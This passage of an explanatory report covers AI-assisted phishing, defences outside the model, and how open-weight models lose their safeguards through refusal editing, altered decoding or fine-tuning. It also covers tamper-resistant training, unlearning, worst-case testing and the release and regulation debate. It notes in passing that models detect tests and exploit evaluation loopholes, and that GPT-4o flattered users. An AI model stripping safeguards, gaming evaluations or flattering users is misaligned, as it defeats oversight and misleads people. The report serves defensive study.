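AI developers have a different source of evidence, since they can see the requests sent to their services. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI says it has disrupted more than forty malicious networks, and similar accounts from Anthropic. Heiding and Lermen also worked alongside Reuters journalists who documented people abducted to scam compounds in Southeast Asia and forced to use language models to defraud others. This is good evidence that organised criminals use language models. But developers can report only on their own services, not on criminals who run downloaded models, so their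 reports will always overstate hosted models' share of the problem.

According to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen quote, more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 or over lost nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of about $33,000 each. The figures cover all online fraud, with or without AI, and nobody has measured what share of the losses language models added.

None of these accounts describes criminals altering a model's decoding to commit fraud. This is weak evidence that criminals don't do this, because the finished email would look the same either way. It is consistent with the trials, in which the people who wanted phishing emails had easier ways to get them.

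### Defences that work whatever wrote the email

Since the text reveals so little, the best defences rely on something else.

In their 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a mail filter by giving it the text and sender address of 381 emails and asking how suspicious each one was. It caught 97.25 per cent of the 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 per cent. The university in Bethany and colleagues' trial delivered about 30 million emails in 90 days. A filter that wrongly stopped even 1 per cent of them would hold back about 300,000 messages, and staff would soon demand its removal.

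Commercial filters flag emails cautiously to avoid false alarms, so they can miss phishing, as the German trial shows. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's filter, it flagged one. They note that the campaign reused the same sender names, so a filter that looked for such patterns could have caught it. Bethany and colleagues suggest labelling machine-written emails to put readers on their guard, but labels will become less useful as more honest people use models to write emails.

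Sender authentication checks whether an email comes from the domain in its address, which the text can't show. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, along with a key for checking the digital signature on each message. The receiving system can then reject mail that falsely uses that domain. This stops a stranger from forging a supervisor's address, however good the writing is. It doesn't stop a criminal who has registered a similar-looking domain, as assumed in the German trial, or taken over a real account, as in the American one. Heiding and Lermen therefore also propose identity checks for anyone who buys a domain name.

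Phishing-resistant login protects people who have already clicked. With a passkey or a hardware security key, the user's device signs a challenge from the website, and the signature works only for the address where the user first registered, so a criminal can't use it if the login page is a copy at another address. Passwords and codes sent by text message lack this protection, since the victim can type both into the false page and the criminal can pass them on to the real site within seconds. In Bethany and colleagues' trial, 463 people (5 per cent) entered data on the simulated page. If those had been real passwords, this kind of login would have made them far less useful to a thief.

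Czybik and colleagues put the most emphasis on limiting damage, for example by giving each account access only to what its owner needs and dividing the network so that an intruder can't move freely through it. They consider staff training worthwhile but note that studies have produced mixed results on how well it works. At the American university, 11.5 per cent of staff clicked despite weekly warnings about scams.

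None of this helps when the victim willingly makes a payment. The defence then is to confirm the request through a second channel, for instance by calling the supplier or relative on a number already on file rather than one given in the message. Several of the models that Heiding and colleagues tested as phishing detectors gave this advice. A bank can also hold an unusual transfer. One volunteer who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial, an 85-year-old retired physician, told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

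## What protects an open-weight model after release

The best defences against phishing are outside the model, in mail systems, login pages and banks. For misuse that depends on expert knowledge, developers also want protection inside the model that still works after release. That protection has to withstand altered weights as well as altered decoding, because anyone who downloads the model can change both.

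### Changed settings and changed weights

Training away a model's refusals or editing them out once took expertise, but free software now automates most of the process. Journalists at the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without special hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

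| | Altered decoding | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | A change of settings, often with several attempts per request | Minutes with existing software, or only a download if someone else has done it |
| Permanence | Ends when the default settings return | Stays in that copy |
| Sharing | Each user has to apply the settings | One person can publish a copy for everyone |
| Refusals left | Usually most | Very few |

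Separate studies of Llama 3.1 8B show that editing out a model's refusals has a much larger effect than altering its decoding. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scored more than 130 models out of 100 on how consistently they refused terrorist requests, giving more weight to the gravest subjects. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 and a copy with its refusals edited out scored about 3. When Howard and colleagues sampled the unedited model at a temperature of 2.0, only 15.6 per cent of the prompts it had refused led to a coherent non-refusal, even with ten attempts each. The studies used different measures, but that can hardly explain so wide a gap.

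Altered decoding takes less work than changing the weights oneself. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more broadly that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, since they have much easier ways to influence it. But this advantage disappears once someone else has published an edited copy. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into four groups, from ordinary people to organisations with resources like a developer's, and stress that ordinary people can download what a more skilled group has made.

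Altered decoding has an advantage mainly before a copy of the model with its refusals removed appears, which can happen quickly. The developer of one program for removing refusals told the Financial Times that he had removed them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Once such a copy is available, someone who wants a model without refusals has little reason to experiment with decoding settings.

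### Models already in circulation

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with their refusals edited out, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News. By the autumn, a search for such models found more than 8,000, according to CBS News. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 29,000, but it includes every repository that advertises a model as uncensored or without safeguards, whatever the method.

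None of these numbers measures how many people use these models. The same model can appear many times, in different sizes and file formats, and some listings may have hardly any users. Downloads are a better guide, but the available figure comes from the software's author, who has an interest in reporting a large number. He told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and that these had reached 13 million downloads. One person can also download a model repeatedly. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone, so edited models seem to have a real audience, but a small one compared with the originals.

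The security companies SentinelOne and Censys instead spent 293 days examining servers that anyone could reach over the internet and that ran models through one popular program. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax in January 2026, they found thousands of installations, about 30 per cent of them in China and 20 per cent in the United States, and hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. Criminals can take over an exposed server and use its model without owning the hardware.

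The companies could read the system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to a model, in roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5 per cent of those prompts could enable harm, which is about 2 per cent of all the models they observed. The true share could be higher or lower, because operators who hide their prompts may differ from those who don't. The survey also excludes models on private computers, where a careful criminal would run one. A suspicious prompt doesn't prove that anyone used the server to do harm.

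Evidence of how people use edited models is mostly anecdotal. NPR found users who said they had made pornography, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives. It also found legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of possible attacks. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can monitor a model on a private machine.

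A developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, whether it is the original or an edited copy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual users. A motivated person can still find the model elsewhere, and the programmer who wrote the removal software told NPR that he is preparing for hosting sites to take edited models down.

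### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous information. Before training, software searches the text for hazardous material and discards what it finds. Removing the model's refusals doesn't supply that information, so an attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

Removing harmful examples from the training data is the most successful of the lasting protections. Bengio and colleagues report that it can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. Casper and colleagues cite filters that greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. One of these filters took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model.

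The main drawback of filtering training data is that it also removes harmless text. If 100 in every 100,000 documents are hazardous, a filter that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others removes 95 hazardous documents and 999 harmless ones. More than nine tenths of what it removes is harmless, and five hazardous documents remain. The filter that Casper and colleagues describe as inexpensive also removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues say that filtering does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks, while Bengio and colleagues warn that it may affect useful abilities. Both can be true, because a filter aimed at pathogens is more likely to weaken a model's medical knowledge than its French.

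Filtering has also failed. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one form of it ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. The reason is hard to establish, since developers seldom publish how much they removed. The evidence so far suggests that filtering works when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but does less for narrow scientific topics and little for general habits such as toxic language or the readiness to refuse. In cyber security, attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge, and nobody has shown how to remove what attackers need without also removing what defenders need.

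Filtering has two more limits. Developers may not discover that a filter was too weak until the end of a long training run, and fixing it then means starting again. And a model that never learned a fact can still use it if it appears in the prompt or in a document the model retrieves. Tse and colleagues therefore call filtering one of the strongest layers of defence but advise against relying on it alone.

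### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training accepts that the model knows dangerous things and tries to make its safeguards hard to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this by rehearsing the attack:

1. The software takes the current weights and simulates several steps of harmful training on them.
2. It measures how harmful the resulting model is.
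3. It adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would do less damage.
4. It also trains on harmless text, to keep the model useful.

The quantity that training minimises combines the two aims:

L(θ) = average over attacks a of H(a(θ)) + λ · R(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and a(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. H measures how harmful the attacked model is, R penalises loss of ordinary ability, and λ sets the balance between them. Ordinary safety training would measure H at θ, before any attack, so it can produce a model that refuses perfectly on release but stops refusing after a little more training.

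Earlier safeguards failed after a few steps of further training, where each step is one update to the weights, but Tamirisa and colleagues report that theirs still worked after hundreds.

This kind of defence has done worse in outside tests. *TamperBench* (2026), which appeared in February, tested 21 models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Defences added during safety training were largely unsuccessful. News reports in August 2026 said that all the open-weight models in the study could be made to comply with harmful requests. The paper also cites a discrepancy in earlier work. Researchers who propose a defence often claim that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers put the best result at several hundred. A likely reason is that a defence works best against the attacks its designers had in mind.

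In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that fine-tuning defences are also vulnerable to simple, already well-known methods.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make removing them burdensome. This helps less than it seems, because one person who succeeds can publish the edited model for others to use. If 300 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking a model's safeguards, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent. A tamper-resistant model therefore protects the public only if it defeats the most capable person who tries. Tamper resistance could still delay the first success, which would be valuable in the first weeks after a release.

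Resistance to retraining doesn't guarantee resistance to altered decoding. Models are made resistant to retraining by simulating changes to their weights during training, and a model could withstand those changes and still answer a harmful request on the tenth attempt. The recovery training that Qi and colleagues devised deals with decoding more directly, but anyone who has the weights can undo it by retraining the model. A lasting safeguard would need to resist both retraining and altered decoding, and the defences that *TamperBench* covers don't yet resist retraining.

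### Making a model forget

Unlearning is meant to remove a hazardous subject from a finished model. Developers train the model further so that it does badly on that subject but keeps its performance on others. This takes much less compute than filtering the training data and retraining from scratch, and developers can do it even when they discover a danger late.

Tse and colleagues report that unlearning techniques hide hazardous knowledge more than they remove it. At best, the resulting model seems ignorant of the topic in ordinary tests. In one case, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading methods. A model can't relearn a dangerous subject from ten examples about something else, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and altered decoding might bring some of it out too.

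Even complete removal would share one weakness with filtering, because a user could still supply the missing material in the prompt.

In a newer approach, developers steer selected abilities into separate parts of the model during initial training, then leave those parts out of the published version. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only on a small scale, and say much the same of schemes that encrypt the weights so that a model runs only after authorised decryption. If an encryption scheme worked, the developer would regain some control over who runs the model, which none of the training methods can offer.

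### Testing as if the refusals were gone

Because of the safety gap, testing a model with its refusals in place understates the risks of releasing it. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. A tester who tampers with the model gets closer to the upper bound.

OpenAI's August 2025 worst-case study of gpt-oss was a test of this kind. Wallace and colleagues compared other models with a version of gpt-oss that had no refusals and that they had strengthened in biology and cybersecurity.

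The comparison with the closed model o3 concerned the absolute level of danger. The strengthened gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's High capability level in either field. If the testers came close to the most anyone could get out of gpt-oss, it was below that level too. The comparison with other open-weight models, which concerned marginal risk, indicated that gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological capability available to the public but would not substantially advance it. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

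The reasoning has merit, but it depends on how hard the testers tried. Outsiders can keep working on a published model for years after the testers stop, and with better methods. The comparison with o3 also has a flaw, because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and withdraw it. The same capability is more dangerous in a model without those controls, so Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold of concern should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. Closed models also keep improving, so a rule that only requires an open-weight model to stay behind the best closed one would permit increasingly dangerous releases.

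When a new model is compared with existing open-weight models, the baseline can drift in the same way. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even if each looks acceptable. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 7 per cent over the one before, the risk would nearly double.

Testing is also getting harder, because models increasingly tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after every material change to a model's training, tools or form of release.

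A worst-case test also covers altered decoding, which is a weaker attack. If the model passes, the developer doesn't need to try every temperature and truncation rule for the danger being tested.

These tests matter far more for biology and cyberattack than for phishing. An attacker needs scarce expertise to make a pathogen or break into a well-defended system, and Tse and colleagues advise testers to concentrate on such bottleneck capabilities, without which the harm can't happen. Developers don't know before testing whether a new model has them, and the result could change the decision to release it. Almost any current model can write a convincing phishing email, so a worst-case test would give nearly every model a high score and couldn't separate a safe release from a risky one. A single successful biological attack could also kill many people, whereas mail filters and banks can limit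 the damage from phishing.

### The argument over release

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, backed the July 2026 letter against prohibiting open-weight models. They cited the needs of defenders, wider access to advanced AI, transparency, and the chance for outsiders to find and fix vulnerabilities. They also conceded that the models carry "real and distinct risks".

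Bengio and colleagues say that open weights let less wealthy groups study models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and adapt them, for instance to minority languages or medical notes. Users can also keep sensitive data on their own machines. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Sirisha Rambhatla, whose laboratory there worked on *TamperBench*, still calls open-weight models essential to research and accountability. She adds that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. Tech Against Terrorism's results suggest the same, since unedited open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones.

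The claim that open weights help with repairing vulnerabilities is weaker. Outsiders can find a flaw more easily when the weights are public, but the developer can't make anyone install the corrected version, and people who prefer the flaw will keep the old copy. With a closed model, the company can fix the flaw for every user at once.

In his reply, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also disputed the claim that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". He can point to his own company's experience. CBS News reports that Anthropic recently disclosed the use of Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it could do so partly because it oversees a closed system. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones,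 and Google publishes open-weight models.

The companies and Amodei disagree about less than their exchange suggests. The companies oppose a ban, and Amodei does not object to open models without dangerous capabilities. They disagree about how to treat a model near that threshold, when the evidence is uncertain and nobody can reverse a decision to release it.

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should open a model only as far as they have shown they can manage the risks. Bengio and colleagues make few recommendations, but they say developers shouldn't release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including those from people who retrain them. They also describe staged release, in which developers give access to progressively larger groups and can look for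 problems at each stage.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, is the most detailed of these. It sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies without safeguards | Publish the weights in full |
| Yellow | Tolerable if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
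| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

A model belongs in the green zone only if its edited copies would also be acceptable. To choose a model's zone, developers weigh what it can do, who could get hold of it and where people would run it against how well society could absorb the harm. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for example, could tolerate a somewhat more capable model than one that doesn't.

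Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, gives the staged release of its own GLM-5.3 as an example. It first had selected security partners evaluate the model, then offered wider access through its servers, and released the weights last. This shows that staged release is workable for a company that competes on open models, but not that the stages caught any problems. Z.AI also has an interest in presenting its release as responsible.

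A deeper difficulty is that the framework relies on an overall judgement rather than a numerical limit, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release openly. Because publication is irreversible, the most permissive developer in effect decides for everyone whether such a model is available.

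### What the law asks of developers

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models whether or not they publish the weights. It exempts models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, but not models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. A licence that restricts how people may use a model, like Meta's for Llama, may not qualify for the exemption.

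According to Tse and colleagues, the main duties of providers of open models with systemic risk are to evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cyber security. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Its signatories include Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which have published open-weight models. Full enforcement of the duties was due in mid-2026.

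Some of these duties are poorly suited to open-weight models, since a provider can hardly track incidents on computers it can't monitor. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges this and encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

A person or company that modifies a model can also become its provider and take on these duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could arguably meet that test. Altered decoding probably couldn't, because it leaves the model unchanged, though using the output to commit fraud would still be a crime. In practice, many edited models come from people who would be hard to identify. Tse and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues both regard it as unsettled who is responsible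 when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

The United States relies on voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and to develop classified tests of the models' cyber capabilities, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*. The article, which presents Tech Against Terrorism's research, calls for pre-release tests of how hard a model's refusals are to remove, and for legal obligations on companies that host models for others.

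Obligations on hosts are feasible because a host can filter answers and ban customers. A removal test would let developers compare models and expose exaggerated claims about tamper resistance. But its designers think refusals can probably be removed from all open-weight models. A law requiring models to pass the test before publication would amount to a ban on open weights, even for models too weak to do much harm.
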